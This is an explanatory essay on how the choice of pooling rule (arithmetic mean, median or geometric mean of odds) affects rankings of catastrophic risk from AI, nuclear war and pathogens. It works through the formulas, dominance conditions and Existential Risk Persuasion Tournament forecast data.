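# How the method of pooling forecasts affects the ranking of AI, nuclear and biological catastrophe

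## Three ways to turn many forecasts into one

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for an event into one. Rankings of the catastrophes that could strike humanity this century, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, usually depend on a pooling rule because they reduce many people's answers to one number per risk. The common rules are the arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds, and they can produce quite different numbers from the same answers. For example, the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a survey that asked AI researchers how likely it is that humans will fail to control future AI systems and, as a result, go extinct or lose power in a similarly permanent and severe way. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%.

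Nobody can estimate the risk of extinction by AI or nuclear war by counting past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because neither has ever happened. Even nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), Luisa Rodriguez calculated a rate of about 1.4% per year from that record (one nuclear war in 74 years). She gave it little weight because only the US had the bomb in 1945, so it had no retaliation to fear. Counting near misses doesn't help much either, because the world could have survived the same false alarms through luck or because its safeguards work.

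That leaves judgement. Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to forecast hard questions. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he points out that participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume these risks are big enough to matter, but hardly any of them state the number they start from. He also says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that in its survey of the general public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and practised forecasters would probably be less prone to this, which seems right,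 but the effect on their answers could still be large. A pooling rule can't correct such answers, because it only determines how they are combined.

### Probability, odds and log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 10% means odds of 1/9, or "1 to 9". For rare events, odds and probability are nearly equal. For example, a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99.

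Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Here are a few values to get a feel for the scale:

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.9 |
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | −13.8 |

When a probability is small, each tenfold drop lowers its log-odds by about 2.3. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% is less than one percentage point, but it lowers the log-odds about twice as much as a fall from 50% to 1%. This stretching of the low end explains most of the arithmetic results that follow.

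Log odds are useful because evidence adds to them or subtracts from them. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have, and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for people with the disease than for people without it. A positive result raises the probability to about 1%. It multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:999 to 10:999, and adds 2.3 to the log odds, which start at −6.9. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but moving from the second to the first would take evidence a thousand times more likely if the event will happen than if it won't.

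### The formulas

Suppose n people give probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the same event.

The arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call the linear pool, adds them up and divides by their number:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is the middle estimate when all are sorted from lowest to highest. If there is an even number of estimates, the median is usually the value halfway between the two middle ones.

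The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, takes a few more steps. Turn each probability into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ/(1−pᵢ). Multiply all the odds together and take the n-th root:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of the odds, G, converts back into a probability as G/(1+G). Averaging the forecasters' log odds and converting back gives the same answer and is easier to do by hand.

Why take the root of the odds and not simply of the probabilities? Because the probabilities would stop adding up. Say one person gives an event 10% and another gives it 90%. The geometric mean of 10% and 90% is 30%. The probabilities that the event does not happen are 90% and 10%, and their geometric mean is 30% too, so the pool has lost 40% of the possibilities somewhere. With odds of 1/9 and 9 the product is 1, and the pooled probability is 50% either way. (For events as rare as the ones in a catastrophe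 ranking the two versions nearly coincide.)

All these formulas count every person equally. Each has a weighted version, for anyone who thinks some forecasters deserve more say.

### A worked example with nuclear war

Rodriguez had four figures from which to estimate the annual probability of nuclear war. The first was the historical rate, 1.40%. The second, 2.21%, came from a 2005 survey of experts by US senator Richard Lugar, in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The third, 0.39%, came from a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks and was for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. The fourth, 0.40%, came from forecasters at the company Good Judgment Inc., who in 2018 gave a 1% chance that a state would carry out a deadly nuclear attack before 2021.

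| Estimate | Probability per year | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | 1.40% | 1 to 70 | −4.25 |
| Lugar survey | 2.21% | 1 to 44 | −3.79 |
| 2008 survey | 0.39% | 1 to 255 | −5.54 |
| Good Judgment Inc. | 0.40% | 1 to 249 | −5.52 |

The four probabilities add up to 4.40%, so the arithmetic mean is 1.10%, which is the figure Rodriguez published. The log odds average −4.78. That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 119, so the geometric mean of odds is 0.84%. The median falls in between, at 0.90%, halfway from 0.40% to 1.40%. (Halfway on the log-odds scale would be 0.75%, so with very few estimates even the median depends a little on the scale.)

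The gap is small, about a quarter of a percentage point, because the highest estimate is less than six times the lowest. Few people would change their plans over it, though it does grow with time. Over a hundred years, if each year is independent of the others, a risk of 1.10% per year adds up to a 67% chance of nuclear war, and 0.84% per year adds up to 57%.

The choice of rule matters much more in the same article's second pool, because the estimates are more spread out. For a war specifically between the US and Russia, Rodriguez had estimates of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01% per year, so the highest is ninety times the lowest. The published figure, 0.38%, is the arithmetic mean. The median is 0.24%, and the geometric mean of odds is only 0.13%, about a third of the published figure. If the lowest estimate had been one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 0.38%, but the geometric mean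 of odds would be much lower.

A pooling rule assumes that all the figures describe the same event, but in this example one counts any attack that kills at least one person, and another counts only attacks that kill at least a million. Some of the figures are also medians or averages of survey responses, so they had already been pooled once. Rodriguez says in a note to the article that formal Bayesian updating would have been better, but that there was only time for a simple average.

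### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A cleaner test needs many people to answer the same questions about several risks. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and 80 experts, mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks. A summary that Rose Hadshar co-wrote with the institute reverses the two counts, but this must be a slip, because the table in the same post has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

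Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. According to passages from the full report that readers discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of superforecasters). One reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction. Nobody has shown this, but if it is true, it could bias every pooled expert figure from the XPT, whichever formula is used.

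*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined an online group made up of either superforecasters or experts, discussed the questions, and could revise their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of argument and revision. Finally, everyone saw the forecasts and discussions of other groups and could revise once more. There were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Groups never had to agree on a number, so the tournament produced individual forecasts that anyone with the data can combine using any rule.

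All three formulas return the same number when everybody agrees, so the choice between them matters because the forecasters continued to disagree. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did not materially change either side's views. The forecasts also stopped on 31 October 2022, so they don't reflect any AI progress since then.

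It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions about 2100, especially when one possible outcome is human extinction. The organisers promised ordinary accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts, also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more the closer those predictions were to the actual responses. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this kind of scoring for questions whose answers come too late to be useful. The hope is that people who can predict other forecasters' answers will also forecast events accurately. There is some evidence of this for short-range questions but so far no way to check it for long-range ones.

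Forecasters in the XPT were asked about two levels of harm. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction means that humans die out or that their population falls below 5,000. For AI and nuclear weapons, forecasters were asked for the probability of each by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

On biological risk, the main tournament asked only about pathogens that kill more than 1% of humans, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. A one-off survey after the tournament, which most participants answered, asked about the 10% threshold and extinction. Hadshar's biological figures add the median for engineered pathogens to the median for natural ones. Adding means would give the mean of the participants' totals, but adding medians doesn't generally give the median of those totals. The biological entry in an XPT ranking is therefore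 a slightly different kind of number from the AI and nuclear entries.

### Why the published figures are medians

The institute reports the median of each group, and its full report discusses the choice of aggregation rule on pages 20 to 22. In the forum post *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between about 3% and 6% of answers are exactly zero, depending on the extinction question, and most of these come from superforecasters. Zero has log odds of minus infinity, so a single zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero whatever the other participants think, and the post leaves the zeros out before computing anything. A handful of very high answers can also pull up the arithmetic mean. The median can keep every answer, because a zero counts only as one more low answer and a 90% as one more high one.

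The results are easy to misread. In the interview, Karger describes the experts' 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 as "averaged across all of the experts", but the institute's announcement gives 6% as the median expert's figure. People might call a median an "average" in conversation, but here the mean could be a very different number. The confidence intervals can mislead too. They show how precisely the sample estimates the median, and they can be narrow even when the highest and lowest forecasts are very far apart.

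### The question

We can test whether the pooling method changes the ranking by using one group's forecasts for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, all for the same level of harm and the same end date. We pool the forecasts for each risk with the arithmetic mean, then the median, then the geometric mean of odds, and check whether the three risks rank in the same order each time.

A comparison of pooling formulas needs to hold everything else fixed, because the ranking of the risks also depends on the outcome and the forecasters. Superforecasters' medians for 2100 put nuclear weapons ahead of AI for catastrophe but behind AI for extinction. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 is more than five times the superforecasters'. The "domain experts" on AI are about 30 AI specialists, so comparing their figure with the nuclear specialists' figure for nuclear war compares two panels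 as well as two risks. The superforecasters, nearly all of whom answered the AI questions, come closer to being one group with one set of answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, which is some reason to expect the ranking to hold. If these participants raise every mean by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. It can flip only if the answers about one risk vary much more widely than the answers about another, and AI is the obvious candidate. In a follow-up project, the institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate over AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%.

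## How extreme estimates move each rule, and when the ranking reverses

The two groups in that follow-up project had estimates of 25% and 0.1%. If each group counts as one forecaster, the arithmetic mean and the median are both 12.55%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.8%. The rules give results that differ sevenfold from the same two estimates because they treat widely separated values differently.

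### What one answer can do

Suppose an outsider gives some event a 10% chance, and an insider with better information gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is 5.05%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999. Their product is 1 to 8,991, and its square root, the geometric mean, is about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%. The insider then learns something reassuring and lowers the estimate to 0.01%, and later to 0.001%.

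| Outsider | Insider | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 0.001% | 5.0005% | 0.11% |

The first piece of news cut the insider's odds tenfold but moved the arithmetic mean by less than 0.05 percentage points. Nothing the insider could learn would bring the mean below 5%.

On any panel of n people, the arithmetic mean is at least the highest estimate divided by n, because the sum of the estimates is at least as large as the highest one. If one person in ten says 50%, the mean is at least 5%, even if the other nine are certain that the event won't happen. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes linear pooling as equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the group picks one member at random and adopts that member's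 belief. The members in the paper are parts of a neural network, but the arithmetic is the same for people. In the panel of ten, the person who said 50% has a one-in-ten chance of being picked, which alone adds five percentage points to the mean.

The effect gets stronger as the answers spread over more orders of magnitude. Suppose seven people answer 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on down to 0.00001%. The arithmetic mean is 1.59%, which is 159 times the median of 0.01%. The highest answer alone contributes 1.43 percentage points of that mean (10% divided by seven). If the five lowest answers all changed to zero, the mean would still be 1.57%.

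The geometric mean of odds has no such floor. In a panel of n forecasters, each tenfold cut in one small estimate divides the pooled odds by the n-th root of ten, which is 3.2 for a panel of two, 1.6 for five, 1.26 for ten and 1.03 for eighty. Cutting an estimate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by practically the same factor as cutting it from 0.0001% to 0.00001%, even though hardly anyone could say what evidence separates the last two numbers.

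The formula works the same way in reverse at the high end. A move from 90% to 99% multiplies a person's odds by 11, as does a move from 1% to 10%, so both multiply the pooled odds by the same factor.

A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean of the odds zero, whatever the other answers are. Replacing the zero with a tiny number only hides the problem, because the result then depends on which number the analyst picks. In a panel of five, the pooled odds are 25 times higher if the analyst uses one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a trillion, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

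A rule that gives very low answers so much influence is useful when those answers reflect real information, as an example from Neyman shows. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and reports 0.04% for that bed and 49.98% for each of the others. Another looks under the second bed, also finds nothing, and reports the same numbers with the first two beds swapped. Anyone who hears both reports should be nearly sure that the monster is under the third bed. The arithmetic mean gives that bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6% because it preserves the information in each expert's near-zero estimate.

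The example works because both experts actually looked. Similarly, the geometric mean of odds suits the pair of 10% and 0.1% partly because the person who gave 0.1% is an insider. If that person had been careless or had typed two extra zeros, the formula would still give their number the same weight.

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters from the group Samotsvety and elsewhere estimated the risk of dying from a nuclear explosion in London over the next month (Samotsvety, 2022). The geometric mean of odds across all eight forecasts gave a risk of 3.1 micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts raised the result to 24 micromorts.

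The highest forecast was 112.5 micromorts, the lowest was 0.0001 (one in ten billion), and the other six ranged from 7 to 61. Nearly all of the difference comes from the lowest forecast. Raising it from 0.0001 to 7 multiplies the geometric mean of the eight by about four, while lowering the highest from 112.5 to 61 reduces the mean by only 7%. If the middle six pool to 24, pooling the eight totals directly would give about 6 instead of 3.1. The group had split the question into steps, so it may have pooled each step separately. An arithmetic mean of the eight could not have been below 14 micromorts, because the highest forecast alone contributes that much.

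Samotsvety published the 24 as its best estimate, "given the extremity of outliers". That seems reasonable, but even after choosing the geometric mean of odds, the group still had to judge whether to count one person's estimate of one in ten billion, and that decision changed the answer nearly eightfold. By comparison, a nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast gave an estimate about ten times higher than the group's, and Samotsvety attributed a factor of only 1.5 to 3 of this difference to how the expert had pooled Rodriguez's estimates.

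The median does not depend on how extreme the outlying estimates are. The forecaster at 0.0001 micromorts could have said 5, or zero, and the median of the eight would have been the same. The drawback is that the median also doesn't change when an insider has a very good reason for lowering an estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%.

### A panel of five

In a made-up example of how this affects a ranking, five people each estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI and from nuclear war. They roughly agree about nuclear war but disagree widely about AI.

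| | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 0.01%, 0.1%, 3%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3%, 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 2.5% |
| Median | 3% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.26% | 2.15% |

AI is a bigger risk than nuclear war by the median, and five times as big by the arithmetic mean, but nuclear war is bigger by the geometric mean of odds. In log odds, the AI answers are −9.2, −6.9, −3.5, −2.2 and 0, and average −4.36. The nuclear answers range from −4.6 to −2.9 and average −3.82. The two AI sceptics lower the AI average by more than the person who answered 50% raises it.

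AI's lead on the arithmetic mean is quite safe. The 50% answer alone makes AI's mean at least 10%. If that person had answered zero, the mean would be 2.62%, still slightly above nuclear war's, because another person answered 10%. Both people would have to lower their estimates for the ranking to change.

Nuclear war's lead under the geometric mean of odds is much less secure, because it depends on one person's answer out of five. If the lowest AI answer were 0.15% instead of 0.01%, AI would move slightly ahead, and all three rules would agree. People's answers in this range can shift by far more than that when the question asks for odds instead of percentages.

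A more extreme answer at the top can also reverse the ranking. If the person at 50% became 99% sure of an AI catastrophe, the geometric mean of odds for AI would rise to 3.1%, again ahead of nuclear war. The most certain answers move this formula the most, whether they are high or low. On catastrophe questions the result is usually closer to the sceptics' view because the most certain people are usually sceptics.

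The median has a weakness of its own. Change the middle AI answer from 3% to 1%, and leave the rest alone:

| | AI, middle answer 3% | AI, middle answer 1% | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| Median | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.26% | 1.01% | 2.15% |

Now nuclear war leads on the median too. AI's arithmetic mean barely moved and its geometric mean of odds fell by a fifth, but its median fell by two-thirds. People often recommend the median because it is robust to answers far from the middle, but it is sensitive to the middle forecaster's answer when the answers on either side are far apart. For AI, those answers are 0.1% and 10%, so the middle forecaster could put the median anywhere in a hundredfold range. For nuclear war, they are 1.5% and 3%, so the middle forecaster can only move the median by a factor of two.

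If the panelist with the middle AI estimate dropped out, the median of the remaining four would be halfway between 0.1% and 10%, which is 5.05% on the probability scale and 1.04% on the log-odds scale. The nuclear median would be around 2%, whichever nuclear estimate was lost. AI would therefore rank well above nuclear if the midpoint were taken in probabilities, and well below it if taken in log odds. A larger panel is less likely to have such a wide gap between its middle estimates, but a panel of any size can have one if it splits into two camps.

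Samotsvety's remedy of dropping the highest and lowest answers considerably reduces the disagreement between the rules in the original panel, but doesn't remove it. The remaining answers are 0.1%, 3% and 10% for AI, and 1.5%, 2% and 3% for nuclear war. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.5% for AI and 2.1% for nuclear war, while the arithmetic mean gives 4.4% and 2.2%. The two rules still rank the risks in opposite orders because the remaining AI answers are widely spread.

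### When every rule must agree

In many cases, the choice of pooling rule can't affect the ranking, and sorting the estimates is enough to identify these cases. So although panels like this one are easy to invent, people can't always get the ranking they want by choosing a different formula.

Sort the AI answers from lowest to highest, and do the same with the nuclear answers. Now compare them place by place: lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on up. Suppose the AI answer is higher in every place. Then:

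- The AI answers have a larger sum, so AI has the higher arithmetic mean.
- The middle AI answer is higher than the middle nuclear answer, so AI has the higher median.
- Odds rise whenever probability rises, so each AI answer also has higher odds than its nuclear partner. The product of the odds is larger, and so is its n-th root.

All three rules therefore put AI first. (If some places tie, two pooled figures can tie as well, but the order can't reverse.)

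Individual forecasters need not agree on the order. Suppose Ann gives AI 2% and nuclear war 5%, Ben gives them 3% and 1%, and Carla gives them 10% and 2%. Ann thinks nuclear war is the bigger risk. But the sorted AI answers are 2%, 3% and 10%, and the sorted nuclear answers are 1%, 2% and 5%, so the AI answer is higher in each position.

When the panels differ in size, the comparison uses percentiles instead of places. AI's 10th percentile must be above the nuclear 10th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare investments. The documentation for the software package *PySDTest* (2023) lists being at least as high at every percentile as one of three equivalent definitions.

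Another of the three uses cumulative distributions, which give the share of the panel that answered at or below each probability level. If the answers about AI are higher throughout, fewer people answered at or below any given level for AI, so the AI curve never rises above the nuclear curve. *Betting on Bets* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for dominance, points out that many pairs of distributions can't be ordered this way. When two curves cross, neither distribution dominates.

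The remaining definition of dominance explains why the result extends well beyond three particular formulas. One set of answers dominates another exactly when every increasing function has at least as high an average over the first set as over the second. The arithmetic mean averages the probabilities themselves, and the geometric mean of odds comes from averaging the log odds, which increase with probability. The result also covers many other rules, such as the geometric mean of probabilities. Extremizing (raising the pooled odds to a power above 1) doesn't reverse a ranking either, provided the power is the same for both risks, because it keeps the pooled odds in the same order.

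So a reversal requires the two cumulative distributions to cross, and in the panel of five they cross at about 1.5%. Two of the five members put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% or lower, while only one puts nuclear war that low. At 5% or lower, the counts are three for AI and all five for nuclear war.

The ranking does not always reverse when the curves cross, though. If the lowest answer for AI is slightly below the lowest for nuclear and all the other AI answers are far higher, the curves cross but all three rules still put AI first. Some increasing function would give the opposite ranking by putting almost all the weight on the very lowest answers, but nobody pools forecasts with it.

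Below 50%, each added percentage point raises the log odds by less than the one before. Spreading answers in this range further apart without changing their arithmetic mean therefore lowers their geometric mean of odds. Two answers of 5% pool to 5% under both rules, but answers of 1% and 9% have an arithmetic mean of 5% and a geometric mean of odds of 3.1%.

Economists use a weaker kind of dominance for this, called second-order dominance, which considers only functions that rise more and more slowly. When every answer is below 50% and the curves cross once, a risk with both the narrower spread and the higher arithmetic mean dominates in this weaker sense, so the geometric mean of odds also ranks it first. Under those conditions, the two rules can disagree only when the risk with the wider spread has the higher arithmetic mean. If the answers about AI are more spread out than those about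 the other risks, switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds can therefore lower AI's rank but not raise it.

### How much extra spread it takes

How large the difference in spread must be to reverse the ranking depends on the shape of the distributions, but there is a simple answer for one standard shape. Suppose the log odds of a very large panel's forecasts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probabilities then follow what statisticians call a logit-normal distribution.

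If the spread is σ, about two-thirds of the panel have odds within a factor of e^σ of the median. That factor is 2.7 for σ = 1 and 7.4 for σ = 2.

If the log odds follow a bell curve, their median and mean are both μ, because the curve is symmetric. The median and the geometric mean of odds therefore give the same probability, e^μ/(1 + e^μ). The spread, σ, affects only the arithmetic mean, so the only possible reversal is between the arithmetic mean and the other two rules.

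The arithmetic mean of a logit-normal distribution has no simple formula, and Holmes, Arps and Reale (2026) say in *Inferential applications of the moments of the logit-normal distribution* that there is no default method for finding it. Many statisticians integrate numerically, and an exact series that Holmes had earlier published with a colleague breaks down when σ is small compared with μ. The new paper approximates the mean using exponential functions. In one of its test cases, the median is 73.1%, σ is 1 and the arithmetic mean is 69.7%. Spread moves the mean from the median towards 50%, so it raises the mean for rare events.

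For rare events there is also a shortcut. When probabilities are small they nearly equal the odds, so the arithmetic mean is roughly the average of the odds, that is, of e^x, where x is a person's log odds. To find this average, multiply the bell curve by e^x and add up over all x. The exponent becomes

x − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) = μ + σ²/2 − (x − μ − σ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term on the right is the exponent of another bell curve, just as wide as the original but with its centre moved up by σ². Its total area is 1, so what remains is e^(μ + σ²/2). Since e^μ is about the median,

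arithmetic mean ≈ median × exp(σ²/2)

The reason the mean exceeds the median is that the ups and downs don't cancel. Multiplying the odds by ten adds much more to an average than dividing them by ten takes away. And because the exponent contains σ squared, the excess grows very quickly:

| σ | Arithmetic mean divided by median (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
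| 2.5 | 23 |
| 3 | 90 |

Now compare two risks. Nuclear war has the higher median, m_N, with spread σ_N. AI has the lower median, m_A, with the wider spread σ_A. AI has the higher arithmetic mean if m_A × exp(σ_A²/2) is greater than m_N × exp(σ_N²/2). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the condition for a reversal:

(σ_A² − σ_N²)/2 > ln(m_N/m_A)

The wider risk overtakes the other when half the difference between the squared spreads is larger than the logarithm of the ratio of the medians. If the spreads are equal, that difference is zero and the ranking does not reverse. This fits the dominance result, because the cumulative distributions of two bell curves with equal width and different centres never cross.

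The XPT superforecasters' median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% for AI and 4% for nuclear war. The nuclear-to-AI ratio is 1.88, and its natural logarithm is 0.63. This example assumes spreads of σ = 2 for AI and σ = 1 for nuclear war, which don't come from the tournament or any other data. Half the difference of their squares is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, which is greater than 0.63, so AI should move ahead of nuclear war on the arithmetic mean.

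Numerical integration gives arithmetic means of 7.6% for AI and 5.9% for nuclear war. For the same panel, AI would rank first by the arithmetic mean, but nuclear war would rank first by the median or the geometric mean of odds, with nearly twice the probability of AI.

The shortcut gets the order right in this case, but it is badly off on the size of AI's mean, and with a slightly smaller spread it gets the order wrong too:

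| Risk | Median | Assumed σ | Middle two-thirds of answers | Approximate mean | Exact mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 1 | 1.5% to 10% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 1.6 | 0.4% to 10% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| AI | 2.13% | 1.7 | 0.4% to 11% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| AI | 2.13% | 2 | 0.3% to 14% | 15.7% | 7.6% |

With σ = 1.6 for AI, half the difference between the squared σ values is 0.78. That is more than 0.63, so the shortcut formula predicts a reversal. But the exact means are 5.5% for AI and 5.9% for nuclear war, so the ranking does not change. AI overtakes nuclear war only when its σ reaches nearly 1.7, rather than the 1.5 that the formula gives.

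The shortcut fails because it uses odds in place of probabilities, and odds can exceed 1. The shifted bell curve in the derivation shows that most of the average comes from people whose log odds are around σ² above the middle. For nuclear war, with σ = 1, those people give probabilities of about 10%, where odds and probability are still close. For AI, with σ = 2, they give odds of about 1.2, or a probability of 54%, which the shortcut counts as 120%. Over half of the approximate mean of 15.7% comes from fewer than 3% of the panel, all of whom the shortcut counts at more than 100%. The formula is useful for showing why spread matters and for quick checks on very rare events, such as extinction by nuclear war. For AI, it exaggerates the case for a reversal, so the exact mean is worth computing.

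Even with the exact mean of 7.6%, about two-thirds of the value comes from the one-sixth of forecasters with the highest answers. With σ = 2, the AI answers are below the nuclear answers up to the 74th percentile, but AI's lead above that point is large enough to give it the higher arithmetic mean. With σ = 1.6, AI is ahead only among the top 14%, and its arithmetic mean is slightly below the nuclear mean.

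These results assume a panel large enough for its answers to trace out the whole bell curve. In a small panel, the arithmetic mean also depends on who is on it. With a median of 2.13% and σ = 2, just under 3% of forecasters put the risk above 50%, so a panel of ten has about a one in four chance of including at least one of them. If it does, that person's answer alone brings the AI mean to at least 5%. If it doesn't, the mean will often be lower, and nuclear war may still rank first. Two panels of ten drawn from the same population could easily produce opposite rankings by the arithmetic mean.

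Real answers don't have to follow a bell curve, and those from the panel of five don't. In log odds, the lowest AI answer is 5.7 below the middle one, while the highest is only 3.5 above it. This lopsidedness pulls the geometric mean of odds (1.26%) well below the median (3%), which is why the two rules rank the risks differently. They can disagree about which risk is bigger only if the answers about at least one of the risks are lopsided in log odds. When they disagree in a survey, the first thing to look for is a few people with extremely low numbers.

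## Rankings in tournaments and surveys under each rule

In the XPT, at least one participant in twenty put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below one in a million, and seven participants answered zero. These extremely low forecasts make the XPT a good place to check whether changing the pooling rule reverses rankings in real data.

### Extinction

Vasco Grilo, in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the tournament's extinction answers with each of the rules. (This is the forum post that counted the zeros, under another title.) Grilo used the answers of about 160 people, superforecasters and experts together. He first turned each person's risk for the whole period into an equivalent annual risk, with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78), because the period, 2023 to 2100 inclusive, lasts 78 years. Someone who gave AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 therefore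 counts as 0.0129% per year. Grilo then left out the zeros and pooled the rest:

| Extinction risk per year | AI | Nuclear weapons | Natural hazards | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | 0.0208% | 0.0084% | 0.165% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 0.00006% | 0.0287% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.00094% | 0.00005% | 0.0136% |

The natural hazards are things like asteroids and supervolcanoes. The question excluded natural pathogens.

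AI ranks first under every rule, nuclear weapons second and natural hazards last. The figure for AI is about ten times the figure for nuclear weapons under the median, and about six times under each of the other two rules. The figures themselves vary widely between rules. For both AI and nuclear weapons, the highest of the three figures is about 22 times the lowest, and for natural hazards it is 179 times the lowest.

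The order could have changed, because AI does not have the higher answer at every percentile. A percentile is a single position in the sorted list, so it converts back to a risk for the whole period without trouble (an average of annual risks doesn't convert so neatly):

| Extinction risk by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.00009% | 0.0007% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% |
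| 95th percentile | 37% | 4.0% |
| Highest answer | 92% | 50% |

At the 5th percentile, the nuclear figure is 7.4 times the AI figure. The most sceptical participants were more sceptical about AI than about nuclear weapons, and the two cumulative distributions cross.

The AI answers are also more spread out, but nearly all of the extra spread is below the median. For both risks, the 95th percentile is roughly 40 times the median. The 5th percentile is about 1/140 of the median for nuclear weapons and less than 1/10,000 of it for AI.

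In the bell-curve example, the wider spread of AI forecasts helped AI on the arithmetic mean, but in the XPT AI's relative lead shrinks. Going from the median to the arithmetic mean multiplies the nuclear figure by 16 and the AI figure by only 9. The arithmetic mean is barely affected by how low the low answers are, and the high AI answers have little room to be higher, since forty times 1% is already 40% and a probability cannot exceed 100%. The geometric mean of odds is affected by the low answers, and compared with the median it cuts the AI figure by a factor of 2.4 and the nuclear figure by 1.4. Both alternatives therefore bring the two risks closer in relative terms, the arithmetic mean by raising nuclear more and the geometric mean by lowering AI more, but neither comes close to reversing their order.

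With 156 non-zero answers on AI, one person lowering their answer tenfold reduces the geometric mean of odds by about 1.5%. It would take around 120 such cuts to bring AI down to the nuclear figure, for example twelve people each lowering their answer by a factor of ten billion. Under the arithmetic mean, the most influential single answers raise nuclear relative to AI. The highest nuclear answer, 50% by 2100, supplies 28% of the nuclear mean, while the highest AI answer supplies 17% of the AI mean.

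AI ranks first under each rule, but its share of the total risk varies. Dividing AI's figure by the figure for extinction from any cause gives 73% with the arithmetic mean, 45% with the median and 40% with the geometric mean of odds. This difference might matter to somebody deciding whether to spend most of a budget on AI.

All of these rankings pool superforecasters and experts together, so we can't tell from them whether each group's own ranking would stay the same under a different pooling rule. For extinction it probably would, because AI's lead is large enough.

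### What to do with the zeros

Seven of the 163 answers on AI extinction were exactly zero, as were 10 of the 161 on nuclear extinction and 9 of the 159 on natural hazards. Superforecasters gave 14 of the 17 zeros for AI and nuclear extinction. If the zeros are taken literally, the geometric mean of odds is zero for all three risks, so they tie.

Grilo considers the zeros unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low number. If so, leaving the zeros out removes some of the most sceptical forecasters and raises the pooled figures, slightly more for nuclear weapons, which got more zeros than AI did.

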